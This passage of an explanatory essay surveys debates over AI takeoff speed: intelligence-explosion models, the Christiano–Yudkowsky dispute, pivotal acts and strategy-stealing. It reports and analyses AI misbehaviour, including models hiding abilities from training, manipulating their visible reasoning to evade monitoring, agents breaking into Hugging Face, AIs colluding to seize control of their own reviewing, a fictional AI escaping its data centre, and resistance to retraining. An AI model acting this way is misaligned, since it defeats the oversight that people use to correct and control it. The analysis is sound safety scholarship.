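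The opposing force is that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked which force would be stronger if AI could do all AI research. They kept the number of chips fixed and considered only improvements in software, meaning algorithms, training methods and data.

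Their test compares how fast software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. Once AIs do the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets a developer run about twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, the added researchers are more than enough to double it again, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If doubling the effort yields less than a doubling, each one takes longer and progress slows.

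Eth and Davidson estimated the rate of software progress from examples such as image recognition, where the best algorithms of 2017 needed one-eighteenth as much computing power as those of 2012 to get the same results. They measured effort by counting human researchers in the field. They concluded that software probably improves faster than effort grows, so the loop could overcome diminishing returns and produce dramatically more advanced AI within months. They stress that this does not require a discontinuous jump.

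They also consider that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run, and that training a new system can take months. They think developers could plausibly get around both obstacles, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden extend the model to include how much automation speeds up research at first, how far software is from its limits, and how much effort is lost when many AIs work in parallel. That loss may matter a good deal, because a million copies of a researcher cannot finish a chain of experiments a million times sooner if each experiment depends on the one before. In a July 2026 report for the research institute Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argued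 that such constraints could delay a runaway process even after AI had automated research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training chips. Algorithmic efficiency, in their model, is how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level. The condition is

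a + b × c > 1

where a is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when existing algorithms are 1 per cent more efficient, b is the percentage by which AI capability rises with that same 1 per cent, and c is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when capability rises by 1 per cent. Studies of older industries and of software find that a alone is below one, because ideas get harder to find. If a were 0.4, for example, the AI loop b × c would have to exceed 0.6.

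In his argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky compared this kind of loop to a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, there will be about 22,000 times as many neutrons after 10,000 generations, but if it is 0.999 times as large, almost none will be left. The comparison is useful for understanding whether a process runs away but not how soon, because neutron generations take a tiny fraction of a second and AI generations take months.

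As a rough calculation, suppose algorithmic efficiency starts out tripling every year and the total strength of the loops, the left side of the condition, stays constant. A thousandfold gain in efficiency then takes 6.3 years at a strength of exactly 1, about 9 years at 0.9 and about 4.5 at 1.1, so crossing the threshold of 1 changes the pace but causes no jump. The same gain takes under two years at 1.5 and eleven months at 2. A self-sustaining acceleration is therefore much easier to get than a sudden lead, which would require the loops to be far above the threshold or one company to reach it well before the rest.

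### Present estimates

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research about 1. Their data suggest that multiplying the computing power behind a model by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to its score. The loop sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, the switch would have to make the company's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

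The current figure is probably lower. In a survey that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model, the company's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, while meeting the threshold would have taken a gain of nearly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and that a gain for engineers overstates the gain for research, because labour is only part of what research needs. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but think the return per point is rising.

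The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. The paper lists one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure alone changed, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the present 9. If research effort is instead growing ninefold a year, the threshold rises to about 31 per cent. Growth that fast is possible, given that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Their METR note on the paper, *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), calls the calibration "very loose" and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

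There are also reasons to expect an acceleration to stall. The paper gives an example in which training needs two kinds of algorithm and AI can improve only one. If each uses half the compute, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total, and progress stops until somebody improves the other. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) likewise compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples, since several observers think agents have so far collected only the low-hanging fruit of AI research.

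Better algorithms may also be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In the extreme case they describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. A company with 10 units of compute would double its capability by raising efficiency from 5 to 10, but raising it further, to 1,000, would add nothing until the company got more chips. This matters for the sudden lead because rivals and governments can see data centres being built, and people can object to them. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

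AI companies report large changes in how their staff work. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected from the company's *When AI builds itself*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the models of 2025. Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August.

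The companies produced all these numbers themselves, and none of the numbers measures how fast the models are improving. Eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean eight times as much progress, and a researcher can spend $600 a day on agents without discovering anything. But the numbers do show that AI has begun to play a large part in the loop, which must happen before the loop can become strong.

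Forecasts vary widely. In a 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, because an AI able to build its successor might do so at about the speed that people do now.

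Even a strong loop might accelerate only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues expect gains first in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and slower progress in messier work. The leader would then have superb programmers, and perhaps the means to break into rivals' computers, but its sudden lead would not clearly be decisive, because it might be little better than anyone else at finding hidden data centres or dealing with foreign governments.

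The same paper describes how this could change quickly. An AI that was good only at optimising algorithms might discover a way for AI systems to learn from very little data and keep learning while in use, which would soon make them better at everything else. Of the routes in the recent literature, this comes closest to Yudkowsky's jump, and it could follow years of the gradual, visible progress that Christiano expects.

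## The continuous view: many roughly aligned systems in use at once

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's doom scenarios leave out all the other AIs. In disagreement 2 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts that a single failure to align an extraordinarily powerful AI could quickly doom everyone if someone were magically handed one. But he thinks such an AI is very unlikely to arrive that way, because developers will have built slightly weaker systems before any system can overpower everyone with nanotechnology. By then, these weaker systems will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research.

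As the first half of that sentence shows, Christiano isn't promising safety. He claims that the first AI able to carry out the attack Yudkowsky describes will arrive in a world different from today's, and that planning for today's world leads people to set the wrong goal for alignment.

### A world already full of AI

Christiano gave more detail in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. He expected AI to be one of the most important industries in the world by the time AIs match people at AI research. He pictured something like a $500 billion project at Google that the public watches closely and the government treats as a strategic asset. By then, AIs would have been doing impressive commercial work for a year or more, and several other groups would have systems only moderately worse than the best.

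He doesn't expect progress to explode as soon as AIs match human researchers. Suppose a company's human researchers double the productivity of AI every year. When AIs become as good as those researchers, it is as if the company had hired a second team of the same size, so the next doubling takes about six months, not a week. During those months, AIs that can do research will also be doing plenty of other work.

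Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities until it can strike, in which case nobody might benefit from the weaker AIs that came before it. Christiano replies in disagreement 3 that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which weeds out AIs that hold back. A commenter responded that training is far from a perfect filter, and that if AIs can hide their abilities from it at all, a large share of powerful ones may end up doing so. The commenter also doubted that anyone would recognise the last system before the dangerous one, since it might look no more alarming than earlier advances.

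### Reducing the danger without one decisive act

In disagreement 5, Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs can greatly reduce the risk without any single act having to be decisive, by advancing alignment research, showing people convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

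Christiano expects AIs to suggest ideas for alignment research, spot problems in them and propose fixes, at least in a small way, well before any AI can double the pace of AI research. By the time AIs can double that pace, he thinks they can greatly speed up alignment research too. He told Filan that AIs would be doing almost all of the alignment work by the end. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check what the AIs produced, but Christiano replies that in almost every field of research, checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

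Speeding up both kinds of research equally doesn't change which one finishes first. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is four years of human-speed research away and a reliable alignment method is five. If AI doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in two years and the method in two and a half. The method comes first only if AI speeds up alignment work at least a quarter more than it speeds up everything else, or if developers move effort from one to the other. Christiano admits that AI help doesn't eliminate the problem. He also withdrew a stronger claim when a commenter challenged it, agreeing that AIs probably won't make human alignment researchers obsolete while AIs are still worse than people in many ways.

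Demonstrating the risk would make companies and governments more likely to believe in it and restrict dangerous AI, which would weaken the premise that there is no other way to stop rivals. Christiano finds it plausible that some misaligned AIs will fail in mundane ways that people can study, such as cheating on a performance review or getting themselves an island in the Caribbean, instead of waiting for a chance to take over. He worries that people will explain such failures away, because developers will have fixed each one by the time anyone argues about it.

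So far, much of the evidence has come from the misbehaving AIs themselves. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) discusses the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents from OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist. The agents followed a rule against tricking people but broke other limits, contrary to what OpenAI had taught them. Pachocki now wants widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet before they continue. This gives some support to Christiano's hope, although Pachocki was already worried about smarter-than-human machines in 2023.

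Christiano uses the physics term "free energy" for unclaimed resources and unfixed weaknesses, such as software flaws, computers that are easy to hijack and profitable work that nobody has automated. A misaligned AI could use these to grow very fast. It has less to use if aligned AIs have already fixed the flaws and taken over the work.

Suppose one generation of AI can find 1,000 serious flaws in the world's software, and the next can find the same 1,000 and 100 more. If the newer AI appears before anyone has used the older one, it can exploit all 1,100. If defenders have already spent a year using the older AI to find and fix the first 1,000, the newer one can exploit only 100. This invented example shows why the size of the step between generations matters so much to the argument.

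A hundred flaws could still be enough, and defenders often take much longer to fix a flaw than to find it. Pachocki writes that the world is in "a narrow window" for using the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems. This is the free-energy argument in practice, but it also implies that the weaknesses will remain unless somebody puts those models to work on defence in time.

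The conditions that Christiano thinks make a rival-stopping act unnecessary also make one much harder to carry out. A participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views pointed out that if slightly weaker AIs have already shaped the world, they will have used up the free energy, meaning the opportunities that such an act would rely on. An aligned AI would then have to be about as capable as its competitors to do anything decisive.

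### Delay and yearly risk

A commenter under Christiano's post agreed that people might make the world safer a little at a time. But the commenter thought this would have to end in a stable state where no AI or group of AIs could pull away from everyone else, and that every proposal for reaching that state looked like a pivotal act. Christiano replied that much smaller measures could help, such as modestly cutting the cost of alignment or modestly slowing the development or use of unaligned AI. He thought people could plausibly gain more than a year of delay per year even without AI's help.

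To see why the rate of delay matters, suppose dangerous misaligned AI is four years away, and each year's efforts postpone it by d years. After t years, the time left is 4 − (1 − d)t, which reaches zero after 4/(1 − d) years if d is less than 1. With no delay, the danger arrives in four years. If each year's efforts postpone it by six months, it arrives in eight years, and if they postpone it by nine months, it arrives in sixteen. If they postpone it by a year or more, it never arrives while the efforts last.

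Christiano gave no calculation for his claim that people could pass that point, and progress since 2022 gives little sign that they have come near it. But he also said the delay might not need to last long in calendar time, because he measures time by how much thinking and acting gets done. If AIs that represent human interests reasonably well can do ten years of research in one, a six-month delay gives them time for five years of research.

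Modest measures could also cut the risk that remains in each year. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent every year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If people instead halve the yearly risk each year, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the ten-year chance is about 19 per cent. It would stay at about 19 per cent however long the halving continued, while with a constant yearly risk of 10 per cent, it would reach about 96 per cent after thirty years.

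No single halving is decisive, but starting early matters. More than half of the 19 per cent comes from the first year. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent for three years and started halving in the fourth, the ten-year total would be 34 per cent.

Yudkowsky would object to the assumption that the yearly risk falls, since he expects the number of actors able to destroy the world to keep growing. If the risk started at 10 per cent and doubled each year, the total risk would pass 90 per cent in four years. Christiano's case therefore depends on whether methods, defences and rules improve faster than dangerous AI spreads.

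### What alignment must achieve instead

Yudkowsky tests an alignment proposal against the task of shutting down all GPUs. Christiano would instead ask whether it lets people build AIs that run factories, write software, manage armies and make policy about as well as unaligned AIs would. He wants people using these AIs to hold their own against a smaller coalition that uses unaligned AI freely. He also wants the AIs to help with alignment and to help negotiate and enforce agreements between AI companies.

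A method that meets this standard has to work at each level of capability as AI reaches it. In disagreement 9, Christiano says today's training doesn't have to survive one drastic leap from low intelligence to high, because developers keep training as intelligence gradually rises. He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can learn nothing useful beforehand.

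Many small steps are not automatically safer than one big one, though. If a method had an independent 99 per cent chance of holding at each of 20 steps, it would hold through all of them 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, that falls to 36 per cent. Christiano's hope relies on developers noticing when the method starts to fail and repairing it before the next step.

The alignment tax, meaning the extra expense, delay or loss of performance from making an AI aligned, must also be low enough for most developers to adopt the method. A high tax supports the premise that somebody will be careless, since a company under pressure has good reason to skip a burdensome safeguard. Carelessness is rarer when the tax is low, and careful developers remain strong enough to affect the outcome.

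The effect of the alignment tax also depends greatly on whether it lowers productivity by a fixed proportion or slows growth. Suppose careful developers have 90 per cent of the world's AI capacity and careless ones have 10 per cent. If aligned AIs are a fifth less productive, the careful developers' effective share falls to 88 per cent and stays there. If alignment slows progress, so that careful developers triple their capacity each year while careless ones quadruple theirs, the careless ones catch up after about seven and a half years. Real developers would not grow so steadily, but even a small permanent slowdown can eventually undo a large head start.

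Christiano thinks the real disagreement comes from Yudkowsky being very sceptical that anyone can make aligned AI competitive. Rob Bensinger, who co-wrote MIRI's *The Problem*, disagreed with this diagnosis. He thought that even if aligned AIs were exactly as strong as the best unaligned ones five years after AGI, someone would have to carry out a pivotal act immediately or everyone would die, because equal strength does not protect anyone when attackers have the advantage.

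Christiano replied that strong international coordination may well become necessary, but only after a great deal more thinking has been done. He expects people to first build defenses against particular dangerous technologies and restrict access to them through laws and treaties. Stronger general agreements, and perhaps a world government, would come only when these measures stopped working. He is confident that this process can start without a single AI company taking control, while Bensinger thinks people would not survive long enough to complete it.

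### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano thinks competitive alignment would be enough because of what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which he set out in 2019. The name comes from a proof that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in certain two-player games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move, then pretend to be the second player and use that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

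Christiano argues that people with aligned AIs and similar resources could use something like any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future. If an unaligned AI would gain influence by building data centres, trading well or inventing a weapon, people's own AIs could do these things for them. People who began with 99 per cent of the world's resources would then keep roughly 99 per cent of the influence. They would not need to stop every unaligned AI from being built, because unaligned AIs would remain a small minority.

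The proof works for a game with fixed rules, but Christiano's claim about the world is only an assumption, and he lists many ways it could fail. The most obvious is that people fail to build aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI, since an unaligned AI would then think better than anything on their side. An unaligned AI may also be less fragile than people, so it could threaten to kill everyone, while people might have no equivalent threat. The assumption also depends on people wanting influence. Some may hand their resources to unaligned AIs because doing so seems wise at the time, or may care little about the distant future.

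Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, a handicap an unaligned AI doesn't have. Christiano answered that he means an AI that gathers money and influence its owner can later use for any purpose, while keeping the owner in control. It wouldn't start a car company just because its owner had heard that cars are profitable. Such an AI could use strategies its owner could not have thought of. But it must then be trusted to judge what its owner would want on reflection, which makes aligning it much harder than getting it to follow instructions.

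### AGI as a series of systems

OpenAI adopted a version of the continuous view as company policy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company said it would learn by deploying less powerful versions of its technology, to minimise situations where there is only "one shot to get it right". In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it said it had once viewed AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems.

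OpenAI described how the two views lead to different ideas of caution. If AGI arrives in one jump, people can only practise for that moment, so they should treat today's systems as more dangerous than they look. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, people learn to make the next system safe by using the present one, so releasing it helps safety. This difference explains why experts disagreed so much about the release of ChatGPT, which those who expected a jump saw as harmful and others saw as useful.

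OpenAI sells the systems it releases, so it has a commercial reason to favour a theory in which releasing them is good for safety. But it warned against assuming "alignment by default" and said that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI also asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself.

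By September 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had become much more worried, as his essay shows. He expects the next few years to bring further jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, and he thinks these call for extreme caution because no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. One of OpenAI's main ways of learning from its models is to read the reasoning they write out before they answer. He says the company can rely on this less and less, because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. This is a serious problem for the continuous view even if progress remains smooth, since continuous progress is useful mainly because developers can study each system before they build the next.

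He also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, though he thinks alignment may not improve fast enough to keep up with intelligence. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training smarter models is that people will need powerful aligned AI to defend against other AIs. But he calls it absurd to race ahead no matter what, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

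### What Christiano concedes

Christiano told Filan that his own story is "still pretty scary" and that he wasn't sure it frightened him much less than a sudden takeoff would. He guessed that alignment failures would reduce the value of humanity's future by 10 to 20 per cent on average.

Roughly aligned AIs could all fail together. Christiano compares an AI to an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review. Such an employee can do a lot of useful work, but may sometimes fake the figures. The employer notices and starts judging performance over a month instead of a week, which fixes the problem without changing what the employee wants. If developers keep doing this with AIs, they will have fixed every failure they have seen. Eventually AIs will be doing most of the world's work, including checking other AIs, and they may all find that the surest way to get good reviews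 forever is to take control of the reviewing.

In his example, there might then be 100 billion human-level AIs and 10 billion people. Having many systems protects people from one bad AI only if the others stay trustworthy when it turns on them. AIs trained in similar ways may not stay trustworthy, and by that point people might be unable to take the work back. He thought the most likely failure was a gradual loss of control, with people like a very rich man who keeps giving orders but can never find out why nothing happens.

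The process could also be very quick. In 2021 Christiano's best guess was that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human workers obsolete, and he thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that it would take only a month. In agreement 7 of his 2022 post, Christiano says there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, and that less than a year may separate a world where AI only does research from one where AIs control killer robots everywhere. Measures that take several years to work, such as treaties or rebuilding insecure computer systems, would have to start well before AI becomes that capable.

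Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, raised a different doubt in a comment on the post. He expected dangerous AGI to come from algorithms closer to those of the human brain than to those behind language models. People would then learn rather little about it from the chatbots in wide use, which he did not expect to change the world much in the ways that matter. He thought it entirely plausible that brain-like algorithms would become able to destroy the world only a couple of years after attracting a very large share of the field's attention, and even zero years seemed plausible to him. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to turn language models into capable agents. This makes the two routes look less separate than they did in 2022, but it doesn't rule out a new method that quickly overtakes both.

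Kokotajlo agreed with most of Christiano's list but expected AI sooner. He took Christiano to expect that in 2035 people would still control huge numbers of cheap and very clever AIs that fell short of AGI. By then, minor disasters would have served as warnings, there would probably be treaties, and alignment researchers would have had 13 more years to work. Kokotajlo thought that world would have a better than even chance of coming through safely. But if AGI came around 2030, he thought takeoff would probably be faster and more concentrated, with fewer useful warnings and less progress on alignment. Christiano put the chance of a singularity, meaning runaway technological change, at about 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040.

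## Whether danger arrives before the power to stop rivals

If Yudkowsky's argument needs a sudden jump in AI's abilities, Christiano's gradual picture undermines it. Kulveit thinks much of the argument does need one. In *Continuity Assumptions*, he says that 13 points of *AGI Ruin* depend on such a jump: 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12, 13, 26, 30, 31, 34 and 35. Point 3 is that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and points 5 to 7 are the core of the argument for stopping rivals.

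Kulveit suggests that people who expect a jump put AI systems into two categories: weak systems that won't kill anyone but won't help to solve alignment either, and strong systems that would help but will kill everyone by default if they are misaligned. He expects continuous progress to produce systems in between, one of which might be strong enough to be really useful but still too weak to kill everyone. He also thinks that people who assume a jump in one quantity, such as how generally an AI can reason, tend to assume jumps in others too, until they think only in discrete categories.

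### An argument that needs only an order

A commenter under Kulveit's post replied that points 5 to 7 don't depend on a sudden jump in capability. Even if AI improves slowly, at some level it becomes able to kill everyone, unless its developers have worked out how to control it. At some level, developers working with an aligned AI also become able to carry out a pivotal act, one that stops rivals. On the commenter's reading, Yudkowsky claims only that AI reaches the dangerous level first. If he is right, no AI is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to stop rivals, however smoothly AI improves.

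The commenter read several other points on the list in a similar way. They took point 26 to mean that developers will lose the ability to understand what goes on inside an AI before it becomes able to kill everyone. Points 10 to 12 concern the difference between training and use. Developers have to train and test an AI where it cannot kill everyone, then use it in a world where it can. Today's AI may be only slightly more competent than yesterday's, but the difference is important if today's can kill everyone and yesterday's could not. A test environment that fooled the AI and allowed every strategy the real world allows would remove the difference between training and use, though the commenter thinks it would be hard to build.

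Kulveit had made the same complaint in a comment on *AGI Ruin* and got a similar answer. The person who replied expected a jump but said the argument doesn't need one, so asserting continuity is not enough to answer it. Critics need to show that useful abilities would come before dangerous ones, and the best way is to name an action that an AI could take before it became dangerous and that would be enough to save the situation. The critic only has to think the action is reasonably likely to work. People could then argue about whether the action was too weak, or whether an AI able to take it would already be dangerous.

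This is a fair demand, but Yudkowsky doesn't name the act he has in mind either. "Burn all GPUs" is only his stand-in, and nobody can check whether an AI able to carry out an unnamed act would be past the danger threshold. The same problem came up in the discussion under Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. One participant suggested that perhaps neither Critch nor Yudkowsky could currently name a strategy that would work and that people would accept as respectable.

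### Three possible timelines

Suppose one developer's best AI improves steadily, passing one threshold in month 12 and another in month 24. The table shows what happens if the danger threshold comes first, if the rival-stopping threshold comes first, and if there is no single rival-stopping threshold because many small measures add up.

| | Before month 12 | Months 12 to 24 | After month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
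| **Danger first** | The AI can neither kill everyone nor stop rivals. | It could kill everyone but could not stop rivals. | It could do either. |
| **Usefulness first** | The AI can neither kill everyone nor stop rivals. | It could stop rivals but could not kill everyone. | It could do either. |
| **Many small measures** | The AI helps with measures that each reduce the risk a little. | The measures add up. | It could kill everyone, unless the measures have made that harder. |

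If danger comes first, the developer has to keep a dangerous AI under control for a year and then trust a stronger one to stop the rivals. The premise that there is no safe tool is then true, even though progress is gradual.

The reply under *AGI Ruin* adds that a continuous climb in which AI becomes dangerous before it can stop rivals is plausibly worse than a jump. To see how it could be worse, suppose that stopping rivals takes r times as much capability as killing everyone, and that capability doubles every d months. The leader's AI then becomes able to stop rivals d × log₂ r months after it becomes dangerous. The leader can act before any rival has a dangerous AI only if its lead is longer than that.

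Suppose an AI needs eight times as much capability to stop rivals as it needs to be dangerous. If capability doubles every month, the leading developer reaches the second threshold three months after the first. With a six-month lead, it can act three months before the nearest rival's AI becomes dangerous. If capability doubles every four months, the wait is a year, and the nearest rival will have had a dangerous AI for six months by the time the leader can act. If the leader's AI jumped past both thresholds at once, there would be no wait. Slower progress is therefore worse for a developer that plans to stop everyone else, unless people use the extra time to improve alignment, defences or laws.

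If the power to stop rivals comes before the danger, the developer can stop them in month 12 with an AI that could not kill everyone even if it were misaligned. People would survive a failure, so the developer could fix the AI and try again. Somebody would still have to stop the rivals, but Yudkowsky's conclusion that alignment must work on a dangerous system would be wrong.

Kulveit prefers the timeline with many small measures. He suggested to the commenter that people drop the idea of pivotal acts, which he thinks is one reason they see discontinuities everywhere. He currently guesses that humanity should aim for a path on which no single AI can ever kill everyone. No AI can do so today, and he would try to keep it that way as AI gets stronger. He compares this to ownership, since nobody owns everything and the economy can grow without that changing.

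On this view, the danger threshold rises as defences improve, because an AI that could destroy a badly defended world might be unable to destroy a well-defended one. If the threshold rises as fast as AI's capabilities do, AI never reaches it. It then matters much less whether any AI is a safe tool for stopping rivals, because no single tool has to provide all the protection. The commenter agreed that everyone should want defences to keep pace with AI but doubted that this was realistic, mainly because people would have to build a great many defences in time.

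### Which threshold comes first

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AI will be, for alignment research among other things, before it is catastrophically dangerous (disagreement 7). He rejects arguments in which self-improvement quickly makes AI lethal, because AI would speed up alignment work too. He also argues that training weeds out AIs that hold back (disagreement 3). From this he concludes that by the time an AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, some earlier AI will definitely have done something slightly less impressive.

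Events since 2022 fit the milder part of this claim. AI systems now write much of the code at the leading companies, and none has come close to killing everyone. But Christiano himself says no reliable alignment method exists, so AI has not yet helped enough to produce one.

Christiano's claim that useful help comes before danger is also compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that danger comes before the power to stop rivals. Helping with research takes less ability than stopping every rival project on Earth, so AI could become a good research assistant, later become able to kill everyone, and only after that become able to stop rivals. The two would still disagree about whether the help was enough to make a rival-stopping act unnecessary. Disagreement 3 doesn't settle the order either, since a feat slightly less impressive than nanotechnology may not stop anyone, or may require an AI that is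 already dangerous.

Disagreement 15 gives another reason to think usefulness comes early. Christiano expects the first very powerful AI systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills to carry out large projects in big collaborations that at first include many people. He says Yudkowsky, in doubting that an AI could practise on safe tasks and then build nanotechnology, isn't considering the kind of system people are likely to build. A large group could do things that none of its members could do alone, even if each AI in it were well below the danger threshold.

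A group of AIs may be dangerous even if no member is dangerous alone. A thousand AIs that can work together well enough to stop every rival might also be able to work together against their operators. Each AI's weakness protects people only if the AIs would not collude, or if people do enough of the work themselves to notice when something is wrong.

People will give an aligned AI laboratories, money and legal authority, while a misaligned AI must get these things by deceit or theft. This should make it easier to do good than harm with a given level of ability. But the commenter under Kulveit's post points out that laws, norms and incomplete trust restrict people who work with AIs, and not an AI that has escaped. For example, people might refuse to let their AI improve itself, while an escaped AI probably would improve itself if it could.

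The kind of act used to stop rivals probably matters more than either of these considerations. To stop rivals by force, a developer would have to find every project in the world, shut it down, keep new ones from starting and leave everyone else unharmed. An AI that wants people dead, or doesn't care whether they live, has none of these constraints. Christiano also notes in disagreement 6 that the hard power needed to restrict powerful computers would let its holder dictate a new world order. It is hard to see how an AI could supply that much power and still be too weak to be dangerous. So Yudkowsky is probably right that danger arrives before the power to stop rivals by force.

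AI could well become able to help with acts that rely on consent before it becomes dangerous. Suppose an AI designed a cheap and reliable way to check whether countries were obeying a treaty on AI chips. The technical problem is narrow, and governments would do the enforcing. Critics asked to name an act could offer this one. But it would stop rivals only if governments wanted the treaty, so anyone who offers it must also reject Yudkowsky's pessimism about law and agreement.

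### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and critics again asked whether their case needs a fast takeoff. The book argues for a halt rather than a pivotal act, but a central claim of both the book and the rival-stopping argument is that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence.

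Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, argued that this claim depends on an unstated assumption. She wrote that people would have only one try if superintelligence were so different from existing AI that studying existing AI could teach them nothing. She thinks they will have more than one if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly quick. She complained that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and she pointed out that it has spent plenty of time there.

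In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. She disagreed, writing that without "some radical discontinuity" it was very hard to believe either that doom was certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

An alignment researcher at MIRI answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials). The researcher wrote that the book describes a takeover by an AI that cannot improve itself much until after it controls the planet. The authors chose such an AI to show that they did not need an intelligence explosion. The story has one dominant AI, but the authors say they could have written about thousands of AIs waiting for the right day to strike. The researcher also objected that Collier treats "continuous" as if it meant "slow". *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, extrapolates steady trends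 and still ends with AIs that improve themselves and kill everyone.

The researcher compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth, found so late that people have only one shot at deflecting it. They have spacecraft and know a lot that is relevant, but they can't try again, because missing would kill everyone. Similarly, developers may learn something useful from a weaker AI that tries to take over the world and fails, but they will not have worked with an AI strong enough to succeed. The researcher accepted that a long, slow period with weaker systems would help, but called it practice on an easier goal.

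Gradual progress doesn't give people a second chance after a fatal mistake, as the researcher says, but Collier is right that it affects how likely they are to make one. Someone who has practised on a hundred slightly smaller asteroids still gets only one try at the big one, but is much more likely to succeed than someone who has never launched a rocket. The asteroid comparison therefore supports the claim that there is a critical try, but doesn't show that it will fail.

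Replying in the comments under the essay, Collier withdrew her claim that the book relies on an intelligence explosion, but maintained that it needs a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems. In the book's story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable finds a way around its trained reluctance to break out of its data centre, and begins to think in a way that its developers' monitoring tools cannot follow.

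One of the book's defenders answered that Sable differs only in degree. Sable combines three technical advances, which the defender considered about as large as the changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in the book earlier AIs had already thought about avoiding retraining. Another participant thought Collier had some details wrong but that her complaint still held, because Sable's abilities jump at the same moment the oversight fails. The participant added that an update could just as easily have broken the oversight by scrambling the AI's reasoning, without making the AI any more capable.

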